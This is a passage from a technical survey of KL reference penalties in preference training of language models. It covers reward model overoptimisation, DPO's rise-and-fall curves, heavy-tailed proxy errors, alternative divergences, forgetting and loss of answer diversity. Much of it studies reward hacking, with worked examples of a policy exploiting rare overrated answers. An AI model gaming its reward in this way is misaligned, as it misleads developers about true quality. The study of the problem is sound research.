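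Using human judges to measure the gold reward at every point of such a curve would be expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model of 6 billion parameters instead. They trained proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on this gold model's choices between pairs of answers. They then trained a GPT-3 policy of 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, using PPO without a reference penalty, and scored the results with the gold model. This design precisely measures a smaller model's failure to reproduce a larger model's judgements, but it leaves out the errors that human judges make.

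Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, and let the initial policy's average reward count as zero. Under reinforcement learning, the gold reward closely followed

$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d).$$

The gold reward peaks where its derivative, $a-b-b\log d$, is zero, which is at $d=e^{a/b-1}$. For $a=1$ and $b=0.5$, it peaks at 1.36 when $d=e$, a KL of 7.4 nats, and returns to zero at $d=e^{a/b}=e^2$, a KL of about 55 nats.

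| KL from initial policy (nats) | 1 | 4 | 7.4 | 16 | 30 | 55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold reward ($a=1$, $b=0.5$) | 1.00 | 1.31 | 1.36 | 1.23 | 0.82 | 0 |

This curve is flat near its peak, so any KL between 4 and 16 nats keeps at least 90% of the best gain. But the position of the peak is much more sensitive to $b$, and lowering $b$ from 0.5 to 0.4 moves it from 7.4 to 20 nats. Gao and colleagues found that $a$ hardly changed with the size of the proxy, so larger proxies did better because their $b$ was smaller. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were little better than chance. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from training than the smaller one, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL.

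The same study covered best-of-$n$ sampling, which generates $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward, without changing the model's weights. The standard formula for the resulting KL is $\log n-(n-1)/n$. The gold reward followed $d(a-bd)$, with different coefficients. The researchers chose this form from data up to $n=1{,}000$, or about 6 nats, and then confirmed it up to $n=60{,}000$, or 10 nats. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL than best-of-$n$ both to improve the gold reward and to reduce it, so a KL budget that suits one method is a poor guide for another. A policy can also change in ways unrelated to the reward, which adds KL without changing either score.

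We can explain the square root by assuming that the rewards of the reference model's answers are normally distributed with standard deviation $s$. The best policy under a KL penalty with weight $\beta$ then has rewards with the same spread and a mean higher by $s^2/\beta$, at a KL of $s^2/(2\beta^2)$. Eliminating $\beta$ gives a gain of $s\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$, so the mean reward rises in proportion to $d$.

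The fall in the gold reward is harder to explain. If the proxy were the gold reward plus independent normal noise of equal variance, the gold reward would rise by half of every gain in the proxy and would never fall as the proxy rose. Gao and colleagues point out that this model cannot fully explain their curves. Either the noise has a different distribution, or the proxy's errors depend on the quality of the answer.

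### What a reference penalty did to the curve

Gao and colleagues repeated the PPO training with several penalty weights, using a policy and a proxy reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each. The gold reward at a given KL was the same for every weight. A larger weight made the policy settle sooner and at a smaller KL, so its effect on the gold reward resembled early stopping. The proxy reward at a given KL was higher with the penalty, which widened the gap between proxy and gold.

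The penalised optimum has, by construction, the highest proxy reward of any policy at its KL divergence, but the objective does not ensure that the extra proxy reward reflects a real improvement in quality.

All these runs kept PPO's limit on how far each update moves the policy from the previous policy, which indirectly slows the growth of KL from the initial policy. The runs without a reference penalty therefore do not show what happens when both restraints are absent. Gao and colleagues could not say why the step limit seemed to cause less overoptimisation than an explicit reference penalty, and they warn that the penalty result may be sensitive to hyperparameters. That result gives good reason not to count on a reference penalty to raise the gold frontier, but it comes from one setting and can't show that no penalty ever does.

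### The same hump without a reward model

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, yet its curves look much the same. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They compared DPO, IPO and SLiC at seven values of $\beta$ each. SLiC's loss on a pair reaches zero once the margin is $1/\beta$. In place of a gold reward, they measured how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the dataset's.

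For all three methods, this win rate rose with KL and then fell. Runs with a small $\beta$ often did best a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data and then got worse, so even a single epoch can be too long. The 1B model moved furthest from its reference model and began to deteriorate almost at once. Gao and colleagues' formula fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL, but a quadratic in $d$ did about as well, so the rise and fall is better established than the exact formula for it.

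IPO ended at lower KL than DPO for the same $\beta$, which may only reflect $\beta$ being scaled differently in the two methods. With the 6.9B model, IPO showed little or no overoptimisation. Correcting for answer length changed the frontier between KL and quality, but quality still rose and then fell as KL increased.

The decline did not show up in the usual training statistics. For DPO and SLiC, Rafailov and colleagues found almost no correlation between win rates and the accuracy with which the policy's log-ratios ranked preference pairs. The loss did not predict win rates any better. To stop training at the peak, a developer has to generate answers during training and judge them.

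In *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024) varied $\beta$ on a broader task. They used DPO to train two supervised fine-tuned 7B models, a Mistral-based model and Tülu 2, on 64,000 UltraFeedback pairs. The scores are length-controlled win rates, in percent, on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 compares a model's answers to instructions with GPT-4's own.

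| $\beta$ | Mistral-7B | Tülu-2-7B | Pairs Mistral ranks correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | 7.57 | 8.50 | 43.5% |
| 0.1 | 14.03 | 9.38 | 49.5% |
| 0.05 | 13.29 | 9.96 | 51.3% |
| 0.02 | 16.06 | 10.46 | 54.4% |
| 0.01 | 16.25 | 7.86 | 60.5% |
| 0.005 | 12.36 | degenerate | 70.4% |

The best values of $\beta$ are well below the 0.1 that earlier work with these models used, but they are close to the point of failure. For Tülu, halving $\beta$ from the best value lowered the score below the untrained model's. The last column gives the share of validation pairs in which the policy assigned the better answer a higher probability. This share kept rising while the quality of Mistral's own answers fell, which shows the conflict between fitting the preferences and staying near the reference model.

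Liu and colleagues then looked at individual tokens. DPO generally lowered token probabilities, but a small set changed by very large amounts. Among the reasonably common tokens that changed most, the end-of-sequence token lost the most probability. A smaller $\beta$ increased this loss and made the answers longer. Some log-probabilities differed by 10 on average, a factor of about 22,000 in probability.

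They conclude that a constraint on the whole answer does not effectively prevent extreme changes at single tokens. The arithmetic of reverse KL supports this. If the reference model would end an answer at some point with probability 0.9, a policy that never stops there incurs a penalty of log 10, or 2.3 nats, at that position. The penalty is practically the same whether the stopping probability falls by a factor of 22,000 or a billion.

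The best distance also depends on the reference model. When Liu and colleagues used Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, a stronger model from the same family, as the reference for Mistral, the best $\beta$ was 1 instead of 0.01 and the score rose to 20.25. Llama-3-70B-Instruct was stronger still, but Mistral scored only 15.37 with it as the reference. This is probably because a reference model helps when it resembles the policy, and a small $\beta$ partly makes up for an unsuitable reference by letting the policy move farther from it.

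### How much distance the data can support

A proxy trained on more comparisons should remain reliable further out. Gao and colleagues saw this effect but found no clean law for it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, published in September 2026, propose one. In their model, the gold rewards of possible answers are independent normal draws with standard deviation $s$, and a share $p$ of all answers is relevant to any given prompt. After $M$ comparisons, no policy within a KL budget $K$ can improve the average gold reward by more than

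$$s\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The bound combines a limit from the budget with a limit from the data. For any $t>0$, a policy within the budget can gain at most $K/t+ts^2/2$, and minimizing over $t$ gives $s\sqrt{2K}$. The $M$ comparisons in the data involve at most $2M$ different answers, of which about $2pM$ are relevant, and the policy has no information about the others. The expected maximum of $N$ normal draws is at most $s\sqrt{2\log N}$ above their mean, which gives the term in $M$.

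The useful KL budget therefore grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so ten times as much data supports only 2.3 more nats. If every answer were relevant to every prompt, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise the limit from 7.1 to 13.3 nats and increase the greatest possible gain by 37%.

To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used a 70B model as the gold reward model and trained Qwen3 proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They applied best-of-$n$ sampling with up to 8,192 answers per prompt and recorded the peak gold reward for each proxy. For the smallest proxy, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation, against 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for $M$. Plain $\log M$ explained 99.0%, and the tests distinguished it from the proposed form only for the two larger proxies. Results were similar when they reweighted the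 sampled answers according to the penalised solution.

The experiments strongly support slow, roughly logarithmic growth. They support the advice on budgets less strongly, because the fits describe the height of the peak and not the KL at which it occurs, and because no policy was trained. The theory explains why gains should level off but not why they turn into losses. In the construction that nearly attains the bound, the proxy is the expected gold reward given the data, so a larger budget can never lower the average gold reward. The losses must therefore come from reward models that systematically overrate some answers.

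### Whether a small KL prevents overoptimisation

The argument for the penalty as a safeguard is that the proxy is accurate on answers like those of the reference model, because it was trained on such answers, and that its errors grow as the policy moves away. Keeping the KL small would therefore keep the policy where the proxy is reliable. The measured curves make it plausible that the proxy's errors grow with distance on average, but a policy can be close to its reference on average and still exploit a rare error.

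Suppose the reference model gives one bad answer a probability of one in a million. A policy copies the reference model 99% of the time and gives this answer the other 1% of the time. Its KL divergence is

$$0.01\log\frac{0.01}{0.000001}+0.99\log 0.99\approx 0.08\text{ nats}.$$

The proxy reward does not appear in this sum. If the proxy reward for the answer is 100 points too high, the average proxy reward rises by 1, and if it is 10,000 points too high, the average rises by 100. The KL is 0.08 nats in both cases, and with $\beta=0.1$ the penalty is 0.008.

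With an error of 100 points and $\beta=0.1$, the optimal penalised policy multiplies the odds of the bad answer by $e^{1000}$, which raises its probability past 1% to almost 100%. The KL is then 13.8 nats, and the penalty is only 1.4. The third step of the argument therefore fails whenever the error is large compared with $\beta$.

A hard budget of 0.08 nats would limit the answer's probability to 1%, and in general a small budget limits the harm. By Pinsker's inequality, the probabilities that two models give to any set of answers differ by at most $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$. At 0.08 nats this bound is 0.2, so if true quality lies between 0 and 1, its average can fall by at most 0.2. At 2 nats the bound is 1, which is no restriction, and the peaks in the experiments above tend to lie beyond 2 nats.

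In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show that whether rare errors can make a KL penalty completely ineffective depends on the tail of the error distribution under the reference model. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding $x$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential $e^{-\lambda x}$ with $\lambda>0$. Their proof raises the probability of errors above a threshold $t$ to $c/t$, which increases the average proxy reward by about $c$ or more, and then lets $t$ grow. For $c=10$, the next table compares errors that exceed $t$ with probability $t^{-3}$ and errors that exceed $t$ with probability $e^{-t}$.

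| Threshold $t$ | New share of answers above it | KL, heavy tail ($t^{-3}$) | KL, light tail ($e^{-t}$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.002 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, the KL divergence needed for the same gain in proxy reward approaches zero. The policy then barely differs from the reference model, so its true quality is no better, however high the proxy reward. "Catastrophic Goodhart" refers to this total loss of the expected improvement, not to the policy becoming worse than its starting point. With the light tail, the KL divergence needed stays near 10 nats. Kwa and colleagues prove that lowering $\beta$ raises true quality without limit if errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and true quality is unbounded.

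They also tested whether real reward models have heavy tails. On 16,000 texts generated by Llama-2-7B-chat, the scores of the 7B reward model Starling were roughly normal, and therefore light-tailed. The result on random tokens was ambiguous. An automated search for high-scoring token sequences found none that would be useful to a policy. The best one had a probability of about $e^{-1340}$ under Llama, so producing it 1% of the time would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. The search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, and the reward models were small ones from 2024 or earlier. This evidence suggests that heavy tails did not cause the humps seen so far, but they are still a danger to guard against, for instance with a bounded reward.

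Kwa and colleagues suspect that those humps arise because errors and quality are not independent. Without independence, selecting harder can stop improving quality even if the errors have light tails and average zero at every level of quality. In one of their examples, the proxy is exact for very good and very bad answers but noisy for ordinary ones. The highest proxy rewards then go almost entirely to ordinary answers with large positive errors.

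### Penalties that charge more for rare answers

KL averages the logarithm of the ratio $\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, which is why a ten-thousandfold rise in a rare answer's probability costs so little. The chi-squared divergence averages the ratio itself:

$$D_{\chi^2}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\frac12\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\Big(\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}-1\Big)^2\right]=\frac12\left(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\Big]-1\right).$$

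For the one-in-a-million answer raised to 1%, this comes to 50. At $\beta=0.1$ the penalty is 5 instead of 0.008.

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* gives a reason for choosing this divergence in particular. If the proxy's root-mean-square error on the reference model's answers is $\varepsilon$, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality limits its average error on the policy's answers to

$$\varepsilon\sqrt{1+2D_{\chi^2}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}.$$

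If the rare answer's reward is wrong by 1,000 and all others are right, $\varepsilon$ is 1. The policy that gives this answer 1% of the time has an average error of 10, and the formula's upper bound is 10.05. KL gives no comparable bound, since the same policy is only 0.08 nats from the reference model.

The method in that paper, χPO, changes DPO only by replacing the log-ratio $\log z$, where $z=\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, with $z+\log z$. This corresponds to a penalty on the sum of the chi-squared and KL divergences. The KL term is needed because under a pure chi-squared penalty the best policy can give some answers a probability of exactly zero, and the reward for those answers can't then be recovered from the policy.

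The mixed penalty limits large ratios much more tightly than a KL penalty does. If rewards range from 0 to 1 and $\beta=0.1$, a KL penalty lets an answer's probability grow by a factor of up to about $e^{10}$, or 22,000, while the mixed penalty limits the factor to roughly 11. In χPO's loss for a preference pair, a modelled preference of 0.9 requires the chosen answer's probability to rise by a factor of 20 if the rejected answer's probability stays fixed, whereas DPO requires a factor of 3.5 billion. But the logarithm still dominates for ratios below 1, so χPO can widen the margin by lowering the rejected answer's probability, much as DPO does.

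An example from the same paper shows how this helps. A safe answer has probability 0.5 under the reference model and a true reward of 0.5. Two rare answers have probability 0.05 each, with true rewards of 1 and 0. A fourth answer has the remaining probability of 0.4 and a true reward of 0. The preference data happen to include neither rare answer, and the fitted reward model confuses the two.

| Policy | Probability of the overrated answer | True average reward |
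|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| KL penalty, $\beta=0.1$ | 0.94 | 0.03 |
| Mixed penalty, $\beta=0.1$ | 0.26 | 0.36 |

A fairer comparison uses the best weight for each penalty. The KL penalty reaches a true reward of about 0.34 and the mixed penalty 0.37, a modest advantage. The paper uses a more elaborate construction to support its claim that no choice of $\beta$ fixes DPO.

According to χPO's main theorem, with enough data the method does nearly as well as any policy that the preference data cover adequately. For DPO, the amount of data needed depends on the worst-covered policy that training could produce. The χPO guarantee assumes Bradley-Terry preferences over answers sampled from the reference model, bounded rewards, and a network able to represent the optimum. The best $\beta$ depends on quantities the developer doesn't know. An unbounded false reward also remains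 a problem, although its effect grows more slowly under the mixed penalty. At $\beta=0.1$, an error of 1,000 points would raise the probability of the one-in-a-million answer to about 1%.

KL and chi-squared are both $f$-divergences, which average a convex function $f$ of the ratio $z$ over the reference model's answers. *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) analyses the whole family. The best policy multiplies each reference probability by $(f')^{-1}\big((r-\lambda)/\beta\big)$, where $f'$ is the derivative of $f$ and the constant $\lambda$ makes the probabilities sum to one. This solution requires $f'$ to be invertible and undefined at $z=0$. The table gives the value of each divergence for the earlier example, where 1% of the probability moves onto a one-in-a-million answer.

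| Divergence | $f(z)$ | Cost of the 1% shift | Closed-form solution holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | $z\log z$ | 0.08 | yes |
| Forward KL | $-\log z$ | 0.01 | yes |
| Jensen-Shannon | $z\log z-(z+1)\log\frac{z+1}{2}$ | 0.007 | yes |
| Total variation | $\frac12\lvert z-1\rvert$ | 0.01 | no |
| Chi-squared | $\frac12(z-1)^2$ | 50 | no |
| Chi-squared plus KL | $\frac12(z-1)^2+z\log z$ | 50 | yes |

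Most alternatives to reverse KL are even more lenient towards this kind of exploitation.

Wu and colleagues study training in which the policy keeps generating answers and receiving new preference labels. For every divergence that meets their condition, they give an algorithm whose total shortfall after $T$ rounds grows only with $\log T$. They assume a finite set of candidate reward functions that includes the true one. Because they measure the shortfall against the best policy under the same penalty, the result shows that learning is efficient with many divergences, but not which of them leads to the best answers.

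### Limiting the damage or changing the reward

All these penalties take the proxy reward as given. Two answers with the same proxy reward and the same reference probability get the same treatment, even if thousands of comparisons support one score and the other is a guess. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, object to reference constraints on this ground. Staying near the reference model limits how hard training optimises a faulty objective but doesn't correct the objective, and it can also block real improvements.

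The early-stopping result of Gao and colleagues fits this view. If a penalty only selects a point on the gold curve, it can at best reach the curve's peak, and a higher gold score requires a better training signal.

Wang and colleagues change the signal by assuming that the true rewards for a prompt may differ from the proxy's by up to $\delta$ in total. For each such set of rewards, they measure how far the policy falls short of the best policy for those rewards, and they train it to minimize the largest shortfall. In the worst case, the whole error falls on the answer with the highest $\hat r_i-\delta\pi_i$, where $\hat r_i$ is its proxy reward and $\pi_i$ its probability. Training therefore adds a bonus for answers that score well but that the policy seldom gives, which keeps the policy from putting all its probability on the answer with the highest proxy reward.

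The algorithm slightly modifies group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that scores each answer against others sampled for the same prompt. It has no explicit KL penalty and uses KL only to adjust $\delta$ during training. Its peak gold reward was 1.43, compared with 1.27 for GRPO and 1.20 for PPO. A more conventional robust method, which maximises the worst-case reward instead of minimising the worst-case shortfall, reached only 0.79, so not every method that allows for errors in the proxy reward improves results.

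The objection predicts the higher peak, though this result comes from a single benchmark. The theory also has a gap that a reference model would fill. As $\delta$ grows, the robust solution approaches a uniform distribution over all possible answers, and nearly all possible strings of tokens are nonsense. Under a KL penalty, the policy instead approaches the reference model as trust in the proxy falls to zero, which is a far better fallback. In practice, the policy starts from a fine-tuned model and training uses only answers it has sampled, so much of the reference model's information about sensible answers enters without a penalty.

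## Earlier skills and diversity of answers

A reference model usually has abilities that the reward in preference training never measures, such as writing code or arguing either side of a dispute. Training can damage these abilities, which researchers call forgetting, and can make the model's answers less varied. Distance from the reference model predicts forgetting fairly well, but the usual penalty on that distance does much less to preserve variety.

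### Forgetting and distance on the new task

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, using either supervised fine-tuning or GRPO with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. They trained dozens of models with different settings and tested them on six unrelated benchmarks, including MMLU for general knowledge and HumanEval for programming. At equal accuracy on the new task, the models trained by reinforcement learning kept nearly all their earlier skill, while the supervised ones lost a good deal, especially after training on mathematics.

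Finding the cause of forgetting required more training runs than were practical with a language model, so the researchers used a three-layer network instead. They first trained it to recognise clothing and to tell even digits from odd ones, counting any digit of the right parity as a correct label. They then fine-tuned it on parity alone, saved about 500 versions per training method, and measured how much worse each had become at recognising clothing. The table shows, for each quantity, how much of the variation in forgetting was explained by a quadratic fit.

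| Change from the starting model | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| Forward KL on the new task | 96% |
| Reverse KL on the new task | 93% |
| Total variation on the new task | 80% |
| Hidden activations | 52–55% |
| Weights | 34–58% |

The same curve relating forgetting to forward KL fitted both supervised and reinforcement learning. When Shenfeld and colleagues calculated the labels that give perfect accuracy at the smallest possible KL, supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. The fit was weaker in the language models, where forward KL explained 71% of the variation in forgetting. The researchers attribute this to noise in the estimates.

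Reinforcement learning stayed closer to the original model because the model learned from its own answers. On the chemistry task, a variant that trained only on the model's own correct answers behaved like GRPO. SimPO, a preference method that trained on answers from other models, behaved like supervised fine-tuning.

None of the study's language-model runs used a reference penalty, so they show that distance predicts forgetting but do not test whether a penalty prevents it. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a weaker relationship, with a correlation of 0.52 between forward KL and lost skill across its models, methods and datasets. A linear fit therefore explains only 27% of the variation. In some comparisons, the model with the larger KL lost less skill.

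It is also unclear why KL on the new task should be linked to forgetting earlier skills. This KL compares answers only on the new task's prompts, so a policy could in principle match the reference model on every training prompt and produce nonsense on all others. Networks use the same weights for all prompts, so a large change on some prompts tends to affect others, but Shenfeld and colleagues say they have no mechanistic account of how this happens.

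### A simplified model of forgetting

Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, prove when forgetting occurs in a much simpler setting. They treat the old and new behaviours as Gaussian distributions with the same spread. The model is a mixture of the two that gives the old behaviour a share $w$, and the ideal outcome gives it $\alpha$.

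Supervised training on new data alone minimises the forward KL from the new distribution to the model. If the two behaviours do not overlap and the model already represents both perfectly, this loss is

$$\log\frac{1}{1-w}.$$

Keeping half the probability on the old behaviour ($w=0.5$) adds 0.69 nats to the loss, which is lowest at $w=0$. The model therefore loses a behaviour it had learned exactly, only because the new data contain no examples of it. Mixing a share $\lambda$ of old examples into the data moves the optimum to $w=\lambda$.

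The reverse KL from the model to the ideal mixture is instead

$$w\log\frac{w}{\alpha}+(1-w)\log\frac{1-w}{1-\alpha},$$

which is zero only at $w=\alpha$. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan prove that both conclusions survive when the distributions overlap. Under reverse KL, an old behaviour that is already correct also stays almost where it is, since the force that could move it shrinks exponentially with the squared distance between the two averages.

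The assumed target matters a great deal here, because the ideal mixture already contains the old behaviour in the right proportion. The usual penalised objective does not fix this proportion, because its target is the reference model reweighted by reward. If the old and new behaviours are rival answers to one prompt and the new one scores 1 point higher, a $\beta$ of 0.1 divides the odds of the old one by 22,000. The same paper finds that TTT-Discover, a method whose objective favours the highest rewards, has the same weakness and keeps the old behaviour only if its KL penalty is strong enough.

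### Why a rare good answer stays rare

The penalised solution multiplies the reference model's odds between two answers by $e^{\Delta r/\beta}$, where $\Delta r$ is the gap between their rewards. If the rewards are equal, this factor is 1 for any $\beta$, so the odds don't change. Suppose the reference model gives a common correct answer a probability of 0.5 and an equally good but unusual one 0.001, and all other answers are wrong. As $\beta$ falls towards zero, the probability of a wrong answer approaches zero and the probabilities of the two correct answers approach 0.998 and 0.002, so the unusual answer's probability can at most double.

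Small differences in reward have the opposite effect. At $\beta=0.01$, a gap of 0.1 multiplies the odds by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. If the unusual answer scores 0.1 higher than the common one, its odds go from 500 to 1 against to 44 to 1 in favour. The two are equally likely only when the gap is about 0.062. A reward model's errors can easily be larger than that, so at such a small $\beta$ they may determine which answer remains likely.

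GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, conclude that the objective itself causes the loss of variety, whichever algorithm optimises it. They single out weak penalties and equal rewards from automatic checkers as common settings in which the best policy concentrates on few answers. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that, with a KL penalty, every answer the reference model can give keeps a probability above zero, and concludes that the penalty "prevents mode collapse". This result guarantees little variety, because the probability can still be tiny. If only two answers are possible and the reference model gives them equal probability, one that scores 0.1 lower than the other keeps a probability of about 0.00005 at $\beta=0.01$, so users would almost never see it.

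Replacing reverse KL with another divergence may help preserve diversity, but only among answers with different rewards. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) argues for such alternatives because reinforcement learning often lowers pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. With a forward KL penalty, the best policy is $\beta\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)/(\lambda-r(y))$, where $\lambda$ makes the probabilities sum to one. In the example just given, this policy gives the lower-scoring answer a probability of 4.8%. But for forward KL, and for every other $f$-divergence with a closed-form solution, the factor multiplying each reference probability depends only on the reward. Answers with equal rewards therefore keep the same odds relative to each other as in the reference model.

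### Changing the reward to restore variety

GX-Chen and colleagues propose a remedy called MARA, which changes the rewards so that the best policy gives substantial probability to all high-scoring answers. Under the odds formula, the unusual answer in the earlier example needs a bonus of $\beta\log 500$, or 0.062 at $\beta=0.01$, to become as likely as the common one. The conference version of the paper, *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, reports better diversity and performance for language models and for models that generate chemical structures. Each direction of KL worked only when combined with MARA.

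A bonus for rare answers needs a trustworthy reward. Without the bonus, low probability under the reference model holds back good rare answers, but also rare answers that the reward model overrates. The bonus removes this restraint on both.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the loss of diversity to maximising average reward, which a KL penalty only counteracts. It proposes dividing each reward by the policy's current probability of that outcome. If the trainer treats the divisor as fixed during each update, the policy moves towards probabilities proportional to the rewards. Two outcomes with rewards of 1 and 0.9 then end up with probabilities of 53% and 47%. The KL penalty is no longer needed to preserve diversity, only to keep the policy near the reference model.

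Optimisation can also eliminate variety when the objective rewards all correct answers equally. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) models training with a reward of 1 for every correct answer and no reference penalty. The policy samples its most likely correct answer most often, so that answer's probability grows fastest and approaches 1 in the limit. This conflicts with a theorem in *RL's Razor* that such training ends at the fully correct policy closest to the starting model. If the only two correct answers start with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2, the closest policy gives them 0.6 and 0.4, whereas the newer paper's analysis predicts 1 and 0.

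The two proofs differ in how they represent an update. Shenfeld and colleagues assume that each update fits the reweighted answers exactly, or with errors that soon become negligible, while the newer analysis assumes small gradient steps on a separate score for each answer. Real networks satisfy neither assumption. If the newer analysis is closer to the truth, a reference penalty does protect some variety, because with a small positive $\beta$ the optimum is again close to 0.6 and 0.4. However, *SAGE* (2026) reports from earlier work that weakening the penalty can raise pass@k, but often makes training unstable or lowers accuracy on a single attempt.

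### Default collapse and lost steerability

A model that gives one kind of answer by default may still give another when asked. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, tested whether models keep this ability after training. They used 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable answers from opposite ends of a cultural dimension, such as individual choice versus loyalty to a group. They trained models to favour one end and tested them on held-out questions. Default collapse means that the model increasingly picks the trained side when the prompt is neutral. Steerability is the share of questions on which it follows instructions to take either side.

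After supervised training, Llama-3.1 chose the trained side on all held-out questions, and its steerability fell from 88% to 0.9%. Its ability to recognise which answer matched a described view also fell, from 76% to 11%. The loss was smaller when the model wrote answers in its own words. Its answers for the opposing side still averaged 5.12 on a seven-point scale, where 4 is neutral and 7 is full agreement with the requested view.

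Dierking and colleagues also trained Llama-3.1 by reinforcement learning with different reference penalties. They write the penalty weight as an inverse, and the table converts it to the $\beta$ used elsewhere. Before this training, the model chooses the side to be trained half the time on average.

| $\beta$ | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.002 | 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
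| Trained side chosen by default | 52% | 57% | 69% | 90% | 91% | 96% | 86% | 92% |

The rise is roughly what the odds formula predicts. With unanimous training labels, the median reward gap between the two answers ranged from 0.08 to 0.50. A gap of 0.4 multiplies the odds by 7 at $\beta=0.2$ and by about 3,000 at $\beta=0.05$. Disagreement among the simulated judges helped only when they were split almost evenly. At $\beta=0.001$, a 75/25 split gave 93% and a 55/45 split gave 70%.

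On multiple-choice questions, steerability fell at every $\beta$ and fell faster when $\beta$ was small. In free text, however, the models trained at $\beta=0.1$ ended up less steerable than those trained at 0.001. This may be because the penalty compared only the relative probabilities of the two listed answers, so it did not penalize a fall in both. At $\beta=0.1$, the trained models put just 19% of their probability on the two answers together. They had moved far from the reference model in a way that the penalty did not measure, much as DPO allows. Each setting had only one training run per dimension and side.

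After DPO, GPT-4.1 mini's default answers lost almost all their diversity at every $\beta$. This is expected, because no finite margin minimizes the DPO loss when the labels are unanimous. The choice of $\beta$ still affected steerability, which stayed above 80% at $\beta=2$ but fell below 25% at $\beta=0.05$.

Much of the lost ability was recoverable. Dierking and colleagues briefly trained the collapsed Llama models to recognise which answer matched a stated view. Steerability returned to 95%, but the models still chose the trained side by default on 90% of questions.

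To prevent the collapse in the first place, they add a term to the objective. The developer chooses a target $q$ for how often each perspective should appear, and training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})-\gamma\,\mathrm{KL}(p_\pi\,\|\,q),$$

where $p_\pi$ is the policy's actual mix of perspectives and $\gamma$ is the weight of the new term. The best mix is proportional to

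$$p_0(s)^{\beta/(\beta+\gamma)}\,q(s)^{\gamma/(\beta+\gamma)},$$

where $p_0(s)$ is the share of perspective $s$ without the new term. Within each perspective, the relative probabilities of the answers do not change.

If two perspectives start out equally likely, with a reward gap of 0.1, $\beta=0.01$ and a uniform target, the odds without the extra term are 22,000 to 1. With $\gamma=0.1$ they are 2.5 to 1, and they rise only to 2.7 to 1 as $\beta$ falls to zero. With $\gamma=0.01$ they are 148 to 1, so $\gamma$ has to be about as large as the reward gap to make much difference.

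Two preliminary runs with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model rewarded one side of a cultural dimension and set a target mix of answers for another dimension. In one run, the model's default probability of taking the rewarded side rose from 43% to 97%, while its KL divergence from the target on the other dimension fell from 0.58 to 0.24 nats. In the other run, that divergence fell from 1.12 to 0.67 nats. The training matched the mix across all relevant prompts together, so a model could meet the target by answering each question one-sidedly and varying the side between questions. Dierking and colleagues leave open whether the method also preserves steerability.

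### Faults kept along with skills

A reference penalty depends on how likely an answer was under the reference model, regardless of whether it was good. If the reference model gives a false answer 99% of the time and the correct one 1%, the correct answer needs a reward advantage of $\beta\log 99$ to become equally likely. At $\beta=0.1$ that is 0.46, near the top of the range of reward gaps that Dierking and colleagues measured with unanimous labels.

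Their results show the same resistance to change. At $\beta=0.1$, the models trained on attitudes to hierarchy, achievement, long-term planning and indulgence all still favoured the same side as the untrained model, whichever side the training rewarded. In a separate test on American survey questions, the untrained model took the position of very liberal Democrats on 82% of the questions where most very liberal Democrats and most very conservative Republicans disagreed. A penalty protects a leaning like this as firmly as it protects a skill. A developer can lower $\beta$ to correct the leaning, but if the same weight applies to all prompts, this also weakens the protection for everything the reference model does well.

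## Limits on the size of each update

A step limit, the original kind of trust region, keeps the new policy close to the previous one so that the current batch of answers still gives a good estimate of the update's effect.

### Why a batch becomes unreliable

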